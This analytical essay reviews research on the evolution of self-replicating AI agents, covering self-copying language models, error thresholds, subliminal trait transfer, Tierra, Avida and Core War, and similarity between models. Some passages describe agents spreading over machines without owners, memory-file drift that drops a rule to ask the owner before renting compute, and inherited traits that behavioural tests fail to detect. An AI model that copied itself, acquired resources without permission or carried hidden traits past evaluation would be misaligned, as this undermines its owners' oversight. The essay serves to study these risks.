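Other ways of making a copy are much less reliable, and a lineage can tolerate only so many mistakes. If a replicator makes $w$ offspring and a share $Q$ of them are exact copies, it leaves $wQ$ exact copies of itself. When every inexact copy is sterile, the lineage lasts only if

$$wQ > 1.$$

The simplest replicator in Hintze's study is a small language model that outputs a program for training its own offspring. He followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The other 17 all had lethal mutations. Copy fidelity was 43/60, or about 72%, so each parent needs at least $60/43 \approx 1.4$ offspring for the lineage to continue. Because the sample was only 60 offspring, the true requirement could be from about 1.2 to 1.7.

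The limit above is an extinction threshold, beyond which nothing survives. Many people call it the error threshold, but *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) distinguishes the two. The error threshold, a term that goes back to a 1971 paper by the chemist Manfred Eigen, concerns two types that can both reproduce. Beyond it, the fitter type loses out to a less fit one that suffers less from mutation.

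Suppose, using numbers from Bull and colleagues, that one type has three offspring and the other has two, and that the first loses twice as large a share to mutation. When the first type loses half its offspring and the second loses a quarter, both leave 1.5 intact copies. At higher mutation rates the second type leaves more intact copies, so the first type, though fitter, disappears while the population keeps growing. Hintze's simplest replicator can't cross this kind of threshold because all its mutants are dead.

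Longer genomes need more accurate copying. If errors struck the 1,791 bytes of Hintze's replicator independently, about one byte in 5,400 was wrong. At the same rate per byte, a genome ten times as long would come out exact only 3.6% of the time, and each parent would need 28 offspring. For Eigen's threshold, *Dynamic Fitness Landscapes in Molecular Evolution* gives the highest tolerable error rate per symbol as

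$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)^{1/l},$$

where $l$ is the length of the genome and $\sigma$ is how many times faster the best sequence reproduces than the rest. With $\sigma = 10$, a genome of 20 symbols tolerates an error rate of about 11%, and one of 1,791 symbols about 0.13%. The formula assumes a single best sequence with all others equally worse. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* objects that this is unrealistic, since it leaves no room for lethal mutants, and that both the position of the threshold and its existence depend on such assumptions.

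*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes a paradox that early life faced. Without enzymes to correct copying errors, mutation kept genomes short, and a short genome had no room for the instructions to make those enzymes. An AI agent does not face this problem because its host's operating system already includes software for checking copies.

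### A genome that trains each child

If exact copying rules out evolution, a language model has to reproduce in some less exact way to evolve. Hintze's November 2026 preprint tests several such ways. An AI coding agent, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all of the ancestral genomes and the experiment code and ran every experiment. Hintze, the only author, prompted the agent, reviewed its code and checked the results. Most of the models have between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, small enough for a computer to train a new one for every generation. The study is best read as showing what can happen in principle.

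In the first mode, the genome is a piece of text used both as a program and as training data, much as von Neumann's instruction served two purposes. The software environment runs the text, which trains a new model on that same text. The environment then prompts the new model with "Let there be life!" and the model outputs the text again. Because the model picks each character at random according to its learned probabilities, it makes mistakes where it has memorised the text poorly, and these mistakes are the mutations. One child, for example, was sterile because a typo in the last line made the program save the trained model under a name that the environment doesn't look for.

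Lethal mutations can't show whether children inherit changes, so Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, to the genome. In one child, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and all 20 of its children had the same misspelling, as did all 20 children of one of them.

To test selection, he deliberately built a replicator that copied itself poorly, so that only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome included 48 comment lines that together set the model's size and how it trained, so a mutation could alter the replicator a little without breaking it. A population of 100 models then competed under a fixed limit on compute. Each had to use some of its compute for its own training and could use the rest to produce offspring, which left the ancestor enough for 24 offspring.

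That is barely enough, since $24 \times 0.055 \approx 1.3$. In the next three generations, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce, but by generation 16 copy fidelity had reached 92%. Every viable model in the last generation had the same two mutations. Each mutation had deleted a line break and so disabled two of the comment lines. One made the model slightly wider, and the other raised its learning rate.

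In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how little training they did, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that hardly trained took 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population was extinct one generation later.

### What adapts and what drifts

Real agents carry far more than the means of copying themselves. To see what happens to this extra content, Hintze followed three lineages, in each of which the fittest of a few children replaced its parent at every step. The first carried a short story that nothing read, and the second carried 100 facts that the model could recite when asked. In both, only accurate and efficient copying counted towards fitness. The third carried a 64-letter controller for a simple game in which a player with a blind spot has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, and its fitness was the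 controller's score.

The controller beat the best possible memoryless strategy within 8 steps and played perfectly after 107, which took 1.25 hours on one graphics chip. The story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282, and 26 of the 100 facts mutated within 300 steps, although the model still answered 84 of the questions. The replicator also drifted in the third lineage, where one mutation doubled the resources needed to make a copy. That mutation persisted because resource use did not affect fitness in that lineage.

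Fast adaptation depended on a genome that made the model's predictions uncertain for the controller's letters and confident for everything else. A child therefore differed from its parent in about 4 of the 64 letters, while the copying code mostly stayed intact. The controller resembles von Neumann's extra device $F$, which could change without harming the machine's ability to reproduce. This suggests that AI agents with a stable core and a changeable part could evolve much more easily than agents that mutate everywhere.

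### Weights as the genome

The second mode has that problem. The model's weights are the genome, and the model writes a program that copies them with small random changes. This avoids the need for training. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, from about one altered weight per child to about one per thirty children. The programs also contained a controller for the falling-block game, and those with better scores had more offspring.

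At all four rates, the controllers improved on average from 50% of trials correct to only 57 to 60%, then stalled. Mutations that broke the copying program built up faster than selection could remove them, and at the highest rate most populations died out. Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, two stray characters had turned most of the line that mutates the weights into a comment, and this variant spread because none of its children were broken. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which exact copies got a fitness of zero, and all 80 died out.

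### Teaching a child, and model collapse

A large model can't fit everything it knows into a short genome, so in the third mode the child learns from text that its parent generates, as in distillation. Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The child started from random weights and learned both the genome text and the parent's probabilities for each next word. After 2 billion tokens it reliably reproduced the genome, but its margin over random guessing on seven standard benchmarks was only about a third of its parent's. Producing the child would take about two days on a rented H200 data-centre chip and cost $100 to $200.

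More training would help, but it's unclear how much. The best-fitting curve levels off at about 41% of the parent's margin, though a straight line fits the data just as well. Hintze measured only the first generation in detail and expects each later generation to lose more.

Researchers call the cumulative loss model collapse. Suppose a certain fact appears in one of every 10,000 texts that a parent generates, and its child learns from 10,000 of them. The chance that none contains the fact is

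$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 37\%.$$

A child whose training data lacks the fact can't pass it on, so rare knowledge disappears first and doesn't come back. Hintze's method loses less than this example does, because the child learns from the parent's probabilities as well as its chosen words, but the losses followed a similar pattern. The child kept more of the facts its parent was most confident about, and it matched its parent least on text unlike what the parent tended to generate.

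Real data can prevent collapse by restoring what is missing. Hintze's lineages have no real data, but an agent with internet access could train its offspring on text written by people. An agent that could copy its own weights would also have little reason to reproduce by teaching.

### Variation without copying errors

Agents can vary even when they are copied exactly, because an agent could change in several ways between one copying and the next. An exact copy then preserves the change without damaging anything else.

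Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further on new data, changes the model's weights, and every later copy of those weights includes the change. Hintze thinks this is the most likely way for a large model to evolve. The model would inherit a collection of text, vary it, copy its own weights and fine-tune the copy on the varied text. He knows of no work in which such a collection is inherited, mutated and selected, and he did not test the idea.

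Merging combines two models into one, which makes it the closest thing to sex. In the simplest version, each parameter of the child is a weighted average of the same parameter in its parents,

$$\theta_{\text{child}} = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B,$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. This takes far less computation than training, but the parents need the same architecture, and it usually works only if they are fine-tuned versions of a common ancestor. Otherwise the same position in the two files can have quite different functions. Published models already have family trees with both kinds of descent.

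Inherited memory files can also make agents with the same weights differ, as with the notes that made later instances more successful in Anthropic's tests. Instructions change too if an agent can edit them. For example, if an agent shortens its memory file whenever it gets too long, the line "ask the owner before renting a machine" might become "rent machines when needed" after a few rounds. The change would come entirely from the rewriting, since every copy of the file would be exact.

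The most powerful source of variation is deliberate redesign. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which agents modify their own code, test the results and keep successful versions as a basis for later ones. In a 1991 essay, Farmer and Belin predicted that artificial organisms might take control of their own evolution. It would then go much faster than biological evolution, because innovations would come from design instead of random variation and offspring would directly inherit what their parents had acquired.

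### Inheriting what a parent has learned

The inheritance of acquired traits is called Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Most biological inheritance doesn't work this way, so a blacksmith's children don't inherit the strength he gained from his work. But an agent that gives its copies its notes or fine-tuned weights routinely passes on traits it acquired.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* contains a mathematical model of how much this matters. In each generation, every individual chooses one of two actions, and only those that chose the one that happens to succeed can reproduce. The same action succeeds for everyone in a given generation, so a lineage that always makes the same choice eventually dies out. A lineage grows fastest if it divides its members between the two actions in proportion to how often each succeeds.

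Imagine that one action used to succeed half the time and now succeeds 70% of the time. The best division was 50:50 and is now 70:30, and one individual in a million already belongs to a lineage that divides this way. That lineage's advantage in expected logarithmic growth per generation is

$$\Delta = 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.082.$$

To make up 90% of the population, the better lineage must raise its ratio to the rest from one in a million to nine to one, a factor of about 9 million. With selection alone, this takes about $\ln(9{,}000{,}000)/0.082 \approx 195$ generations. The model leaves out mutation, so this would never happen if no agent divided 70:30 at the start.

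Suppose the other lineage learns. If each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best division, and its offspring inherit the improvement, only a tenth of the original gap is left after 22 generations. This works even if no agent starts with the right behaviour.

Agents could speed this up by trying several variants of themselves in each generation and keeping the best before they learn. With four variants, each able to close up to a tenth of the gap, the process takes about 12 generations in the model. Each additional variant helps less, and no number of them could reduce the total below about 11 generations. On an easier problem, where one lucky variant could close the whole gap, four variants would usually get there in one or two generations.

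These figures generously assume that learning and search always move in the right direction and that an outside evaluator always identifies the best variant. The qualitative difference is more robust than the numbers. Selection takes time because a rare type has to multiply, whereas a lineage that learns can improve all its members at once. As it learns, it also becomes more like its competitors, which weakens selection between them.

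### Subliminal learning

A child can also inherit traits that nobody intended to pass on. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can acquire another model's preferences from seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with, say, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers, and it sometimes developed a fondness for cats, though the data never mentioned them.

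*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains how this can happen when both models start from the same weights, $\theta_0$. The teacher has moved a small distance $\varepsilon$ from there in some direction $d$ of length 1, so its weights are $\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon d$. Training on the teacher's numbers changes the student's weights by some small amount $\delta$. The squared distance between student and teacher then changes by

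$$\lVert \theta_0 + \delta - \theta_T \rVert^2 - \lVert \theta_0 - \theta_T \rVert^2 = \lVert \delta \rVert^2 - 2\varepsilon\,\delta^\top d.$$

If $\delta$ points even partly in the direction $d$, then $\delta^\top d$ is positive, and a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers tends to produce such a step. But $d$ also includes the teacher's preference for cats, so the student picks up some of that too.

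This explanation predicts that the effect depends on a common origin. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this, since numbers from an OLMo model did not increase a Qwen model's preference for cats, dogs or tigers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer between unrelated models, but it was much weaker. Among small Pythia students that chose the teacher's animal more often than any student in a control group, the median increase in the probability of naming that animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, 6.0 points when they shared only their random starting weights, and 0.8 points when they didn't share those either.

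Researchers also disagree about which kinds of training allow the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. However, Tang and colleagues observed it when they trained all of a model's weights.

Removing suspicious content doesn't reliably stop a teacher model from passing traits to its student. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that traits can pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference and by 18.1 when the text contradicted it. The inherited trait can also differ from the original. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a preference for a colour similar to its teacher's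 favourite, sometimes more strongly than for the favourite itself.

Whether such traits last for many generations matters more for evolution. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations in three lineages. Each student was a fresh copy of the same base model, fine-tuned on numbers generated by its predecessor. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to a set of test questions about animals. The first generation of students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The base model never did in 300 answers. Two of the three lineages were chosen because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so other lineages may keep less of the preference.

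When the system prompt was blank, the tenth-generation students didn't mention owls at all. Their internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the teachers', and adding a student's shift to an untouched base model made that model mention owls in about 19% of answers. A test of behaviour can therefore miss something an agent has inherited. It isn't known whether a student that never shows a trait can still pass it on.

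Traits don't usually get stronger along such a line. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as flattery, superstition or contempt for people and trained each new model on text written by the previous one. Most traits faded or stayed about the same. When one did grow, the writing usually deteriorated, and one superstitious lineage ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis. The exception was a method in which each model continued from its predecessor's weights and learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. Several traits then grew steadily, in some runs to an extreme. Periodically restarting from the original model prevented most of this growth, but an agent that repeatedly fine-tunes itself and copies the result would also continue from altered weights and would not restart by default.

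### Whether evolution among copies limits itself

Hintze argues that evolution among self-copying models may stop itself. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so replicators that copy more accurately leave more working offspring. In organisms, chance and the resources that accurate copying requires keep the mutation rate above zero. A language model can reduce the rate to zero, as models in his twelve frozen populations did by accident, after which its descendants no longer change.

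The argument is convincing for accidental mutation but much weaker for changes that agents make on purpose, because an agent can test an altered version before copying it and throw away the failures. Variation then requires running tests instead of producing many broken offspring.

Suppose one agent copies itself exactly and doubles its numbers every generation. Another spends a tenth of its resources on testing changes, so its numbers grow by a factor of only 1.8 per generation, but after every five generations it finds an improvement that raises this factor by 15%. The second lineage overtakes the first in the thirteenth generation. If the improvements then ran out, a descendant that stopped testing would leave about 11% more copies per generation than one that continued, and exact copiers would eventually outnumber testers again.

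So the argument holds where agents have nothing left to gain from changing. That could be true of a simple replicator on forgotten devices that nobody updates. It is less likely where owners patch weaknesses, prices change and other agents compete for the same machines. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* reaches a compatible result, that the best number of variants to try is larger when searching takes few resources or the problem is easy, and smaller when agents already learn well without searching. Agents might also copy themselves exactly for other reasons, such as to preserve their values.

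Hintze grants that a model which copied its weights and fine-tuned the copies would escape the dead end, but he would call this "Lamarckian self-modification" instead of Darwinian evolution. That is partly a matter of definition. Lewontin's conditions don't require variation to be accidental, so self-modifying agents would meet them if the modifications affected how many copies each agent left. In Hintze's populations, mutation was blind and selection accounted for the improvement in copying. Selection would explain less among agents that redesign themselves, because much of the improvement would come from what they know and are trying to achieve.

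An agent might redesign itself to write better software or to please its owner rather than to leave more copies, and some of those changes would reduce its numbers. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* finds that when the standard for judging variants is wrong, more search only brings a lineage to the wrong behaviour faster. Because selection acts on actual reproduction, it can eventually correct this, though possibly very slowly. Among self-replicating agents, lineages whose standards happened to favour spreading would therefore outgrow the others, even if every change in every lineage was deliberate.

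## How populations of copies divide into kinds and compete

A lineage that outgrows the others may replace them, or it may fill the machines that suit it and leave the rest to its competitors. Three notions help to describe what happens to a population in the meantime:

- **Divergence.** Lineages become more different from one another.
- **Diversity.** Several kinds exist side by side.
- **Novelty.** A kind appears that did not exist before.

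Divergence, diversity and novelty can each arise without the others. If two slightly different lineages specialise, one in translation and one in bookkeeping, they diverge, but there are still only two kinds, and other agents already do both jobs. An owner who installs ten existing agents on a network makes it more diverse, although no lineage has changed. If one agent finds a new way to copy itself and its descendants replace all other agents, something new has appeared, but the population has only one kind.

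### Niches and competitive exclusion

The logistic equation describes how one kind of agent fills the machines open to it. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, working independently in the 1920s and 1930s, extended it to two kinds that compete. If $N_1$ and $N_2$ are their numbers, then

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = r_1N_1\left(1-\frac{N_1+\alpha_{12}N_2}{K_1}\right), \qquad \frac{dN_2}{dt} = r_2N_2\left(1-\frac{N_2+\alpha_{21}N_1}{K_2}\right).$$

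As before, $r$ is a growth rate and $K$ is the number of copies a kind would reach on its own. The competition coefficient $\alpha_{12}$ measures how much one copy of kind 2 limits the growth of kind 1, compared with one more copy of kind 1. At 0, kind 2 has no effect on kind 1, and at 1, a copy of kind 2 limits kind 1 as much as another copy of kind 1 would.

Suppose both kinds have a capacity of 1,000 and both coefficients are 0.5. If $N$ is the number of copies of each kind, growth stops when $N + 0.5N = 1{,}000$, or at about 667 copies each. Together they have more copies than either could have alone, because they partly use different machines.

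With coefficients of 1.2, the same calculation gives about 455 copies each, but this balance is unstable. If the growth rates are equal, whichever kind starts with a few more copies will end up with all 1,000 places, and the other will go extinct. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. A coefficient above 1 means that each copy harms the other kind more than its own, which software can easily do. Mirai, for example, killed rival malware on the devices it captured and closed the routes by which more could get in.

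The model also shows when a newcomer can establish itself. If kind 1 is at its capacity and kind 2 has only a few copies, kind 2 grows if

$$K_2 > \alpha_{21}K_1.$$

If two agents rely on partly different resources, so that both competition coefficients are 0.5, a newcomer that could reach only 600 copies by itself can survive alongside an established population of 1,000, and the two settle at about 133 and 933 copies. If they rely on the same resources, so that both coefficients are 1, a newcomer with a capacity of 990 dies out against the same population. The newcomer's growth rate isn't part of the condition for survival, though an agent that copies itself more successfully may also have a higher capacity.

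For AI agents, the most obvious limiting resource is compute. Two agents that need the same data-centre chips have competition coefficients near 1, while an agent on such chips and one on TV boxes hardly compete. Money limits agents that rent their machines. A translation agent and a bookkeeping agent earn it from different customers, but they still compete if they bid for the same chips. Any number of agents can learn from the same text, but data becomes scarce when using it destroys its value, as with a stolen password that the owner changes after the first break-in. Personas that need an audience compete for human attention, because an hour someone spends with one is not available to another.

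In simple models of this type, the number of kinds that can coexist in a steady state is at most the number of limiting resources. If agents were limited mainly by compute, very few kinds could coexist. Real environments usually support more kinds than these models predict. A lake can hold dozens of species of plankton on a handful of nutrients, probably in part because conditions keep changing. The equations also treat the coefficients as fixed, but an agent that can redesign itself could move to another niche when it starts losing, or into a competitor's niche when that looks better.

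### Parasites in Tierra

Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a system in which short programs compete for processor time and memory (*Self-replication and Computational Universality*, 2025). Ray wrote the ancestor, an 80-instruction program that measures its own length, reserves free memory and copies itself there. Random errors change some of the copies. When the memory fills up, the system deletes programs, starting with the oldest and those that cause the most errors.

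Before long, 45-instruction programs appeared in Tierra that had lost the code for copying. They could still reproduce because a Tierra program finds its copying code by searching nearby memory for a marker, and it can run a neighbour's instructions. These parasites copied faster than their hosts because they were shorter, but they couldn't replace the hosts because they needed one nearby to reproduce.

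New hosts then evolved that the parasites couldn't use. Ray also found hyper-parasites. A parasite that ran a hyper-parasite's copying code lost its record of what it was copying and made copies of the hyper-parasite instead. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites out. Once nearly every program was a hyper-parasite, some evolved that could reproduce only with the help of similar neighbours. Cheats then appeared that exploited this cooperation.

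All of this happened in Tierra's uniform memory, which had no separate resources to specialise in. The niches consisted of other programs, so every successful kind created an opening for something that could exploit it. Such openings were not endless, however, and *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes Tierra's dynamics as interesting but limited.

### Specialists in Avida

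Avida, a later system, gives each program its own memory and gives extra running time to programs that compute certain logical functions. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski and colleagues started 50 populations of 3,600 programs from an ancestor that could copy itself but not compute any of these functions. They rewarded nine functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, which checks two numbers bit by bit for equality, evolved in 23 of the populations. When the researchers rewarded only that function, it evolved in none of 50 populations.

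The successful populations had built on simpler functions, but no particular one was essential. They reached the same ability by different routes, converging in behaviour but not in code. The ability was also new, since nothing in the ancestor performed it.

Any number of programs could collect the same reward in that experiment, so little stopped the fittest kind from taking over. Stephanie Chow and colleagues (2004) made the rewards depletable. Each function drew on its own resource, which flowed in at a fixed rate and became scarce if many programs used it. This gave an advantage to programs that did something unusual, and the population split into coexisting specialists, even though the environment was the same everywhere. The number of kinds was highest when the supply was intermediate. When it was plentiful, programs did not deplete each other's resources, and a single kind could again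 perform all the functions.

Later experiments added parasites. In the networks Miguel Fortuna and colleagues described in 2013, a parasite could infect a host only if they shared a function. Hosts could therefore escape by changing which functions they computed, and parasites had to change theirs to keep infecting them. Luis Zaman and colleagues reported in 2014 that hosts evolving alongside parasites acquired more complex functions than hosts evolving alone.

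### Replicators that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida both began with a human-written replicator. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues instead began with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes, in a programming language with ten instructions. In each round, their software joined strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite itself, and then separated the two halves. Although the software didn't reward any behavior, self-replicators took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of 1,000 runs.

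Luck in the starting strings explains very few of the takeovers by replicators. When the researchers stopped after 128 rounds, replicators had taken over in only 3 of 1,000 runs, compared with 22% of runs when the researchers had put a working replicator in at the start. Random mutation wasn't necessary either, since replicators took over in about half of the runs without it. Most replicators arose because strings rewrote each other. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares these replicators to the numerical organisms of the mathematician Nils Barricelli, in which self-copying structures also formed from simple interacting elements.

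A takeover usually destroys diversity. The researchers tagged every byte to trace where the code came from, and the number of different tags dropped sharply as copies of a few bytes filled the soup. In the run they followed most closely, the first replicator emerged after about 2,355 rounds. It couldn't cope with zeros, which then spread through the soup, and a new family of replicators took over. New kinds replaced old ones, but the population had hardly any diversity.

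The researchers also put 32,400 programs on a 240 by 135 grid, where each could interact only with others at most two places away in either direction. A replicator that doubled every round would take over a well-mixed soup of this size in about 15 rounds, but one that starts in the middle of the grid needs at least 60 rounds to reach the far edges. Different replicators could therefore establish themselves in different places and compete where they met.

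In a second language, one replicator first covered the whole grid, and then its descendants diverged. After 20,000 steps, the grid still held several slightly different replicators, and none of them ever dominated. This is probably the clearest example of divergence in these experiments.

### Language models that evolve fighting programs

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model instead of random changes to modify programs in Core War, a programming game from 1984. In the game, small programs called warriors share a memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and each is designed to make the others crash. Some scatter destructive instructions, some search for opponents, and some survive by copying themselves to many places in the memory.

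GPT-4.1 mini wrote and rewrote the warriors, and an outside program tested them and kept the best. This set-up is a genetic algorithm, so it shows how programs adapt to competitors but not how they would spread by themselves. Each round searched for a warrior that could beat the winners of earlier rounds. Biologists call such a race a Red Queen dynamic, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place.

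A single round against one opponent produced specialists. The researchers ran one round against each of 294 warriors written by people. Between them, the resulting programs beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written warriors, but each program beat or tied with only 27.9% on average. The researchers then ran the full process from 96 different starting points, and over successive rounds the warriors did better against human-written opponents they had never faced.

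Warriors from different runs also became more alike in behaviour, even though the 96 runs had no contact. Kumar and colleagues measured behaviour by how well a warrior did against each of 317 human-written warriors. These scores came to vary less between runs, but the variation in the code stayed about the same. The convergence was weak and showed up only in statistics across many runs.

Some of the similarity between warriors may come from how it was measured, since warriors that beat nearly everyone must have similar results however they win. Some may also come from using the same language model in all the runs. Still, it makes sense that a warrior that has to cope with every kind of opponent would become an all-rounder. By contrast, a parasite in Tierra only had to exploit its host, and a specialist in Avida only had to find a resource that few others used.

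Diversity within each run also helped. The search sorted warriors by how many processes they started and how much memory they used. A new warrior could displace only one in the same category, so each category was in effect a protected niche. When the researchers removed the categories, the search produced worse warriors, especially in later rounds. The best warriors sometimes descended from programs that would have lost an open competition.

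A population of warriors may also cycle through the same strategies, as in rock, paper, scissors. The researchers found many trios of winners in which each beat one of the others and lost to the third. The number of such trios fell by 77% when new warriors had to fight as many as ten earlier winners instead of only the latest. Constant change is therefore poor evidence of novelty, because a population that isn't tested against old opponents can keep returning to strategies it has already tried.

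### Family trees of published models

Developers have been modifying and republishing AI models for years, creating family trees of models. People choose what to copy, so these models don't replicate themselves, but the trees show what happens when thousands of developers start from the same ancestors. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*.

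One family tree of models begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members in five generations. Of Granite's 18 direct children, only two have children of their own. Some other lineages are nearly 40 generations deep, but users seem to prefer models from earlier generations. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7% of downloads go to models that developers have modified in two or more rounds.

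Laufer and colleagues treated the descriptive data attached to each model, such as its licence, languages and task, as if it were DNA. Related models shared more of this data than unrelated ones did. Surprisingly, two models fine-tuned from the same parent were usually more similar to each other than to the parent.

Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose each child independently changes a certain trait with probability $m$. A child then matches its parent with probability $1-m$. Even if every change leads to the same new value, two siblings match with probability

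$$(1-m)^2 + m^2,$$

which is larger than $1-m$ only if $m$ is above one half. At $m = 0.8$, for example, siblings match 68% of the time and a child matches its parent 20% of the time. So at least some traits must change in most children, and in the same direction.

In the data, licences tended to become more permissive, supported languages narrowed towards English, and documentation got shorter. But licences changed in only 15% of cases, too few to explain why siblings are more alike than parent and child. Labels that fine-tuning software adds automatically are a more likely cause of that similarity, especially since about 30% of the derived models have descriptions that mention automatic generation.

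On these measures, siblings diverge from their parent but not from each other. It is unclear how far this applies to the models' behaviour. The study compared the models' descriptions, not their weights, and could include only family relationships that developers had recorded.

### Similarity between separately built models

Models from different companies have no common parent in these records, but they often answer alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means practically identical. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between different models' answers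 to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

That comparison makes the models look more alike than they are, because any two answers to the same request will have something in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of answers giving different ideas in response to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, which the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. How much of it is specific to AI is unknown, because neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

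Jiang and colleagues found that the models' metaphors for time fell into two groups, one describing it as a river and the other as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues found many more comparisons in their sample, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. But 80.5% of those answers mentioned a river, as did 90.2% of the answers in a set that Jiang and colleagues supplied. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and changing the prompt made answers more diverse. Evidently, the models can produce alternatives that rarely appear by default.

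Researchers also disagree about the trend. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) reports that answers from different companies' models have grown more similar over three years. On a task that asks for original uses of everyday objects, the average distance between embeddings fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in embeddings but often the opposite in more specific measures. The table gives some of its results for five families of open-weight models from 2024 to 2026.

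| Feature of the answers | Change in the difference between models |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | −10.0% |
| Content, sentence by sentence | +9.6% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock opening phrases | +85.1% |
| Stock closing phrases | +169.0% |

The models became less like each other on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, and each model became more repetitive on most measures. Model sizes varied from year to year, so the causes are uncertain. The two findings are compatible, since models may increasingly agree on the general idea of an answer while developing it in more distinctive ways. Sentence-by-sentence comparison also matched people's judgements of meaning better than embeddings did.

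Mistakes are in some ways better evidence of similarity between models than creative answers are, because good models should agree whenever they are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a different set of questions, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

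Some of that increase may come from faulty answer keys. If the official answer is wrong for 5% of questions and a model answers those correctly, they will make up a third of its recorded errors if it gets another 10% of questions wrong, but only a ninth if it gets another 40% wrong. Good models would then seem to share mistakes when they had in fact given the same correct answers. Faulty keys can't explain why models from the same company agree more even after controlling for accuracy.

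Forecasting results need even more caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. An error here is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Imagine two forecasters who know nothing and independently pick probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half of the events happen, their errors correlate at

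$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.04} \approx 0.86,$$

where 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes and 0.04 that of the forecasts. A high correlation therefore doesn't show by itself that models reason alike.

Copies of the same model do seem to add very little variety. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) recorded whether each agent was right or wrong on a set of questions and found an average correlation of 0.679 between agents that ran on the same model. The number of independent forecasters to which $N$ such agents correspond is

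$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. Ten agents therefore count for about 1.4. In the experiment, a market of ten was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%. A population of a million copies could be similarly uniform unless its members had different memories or instructions.

### What pulls lineages apart and what holds them together

Separate niches are probably the strongest force for divergence. Agents that depend on different customers or machines must learn different things, and selection can then favour different traits, as it did in Hintze's lineage that adapted to a single game. Copies that all look for the same unprotected chips face much less pressure to diverge.

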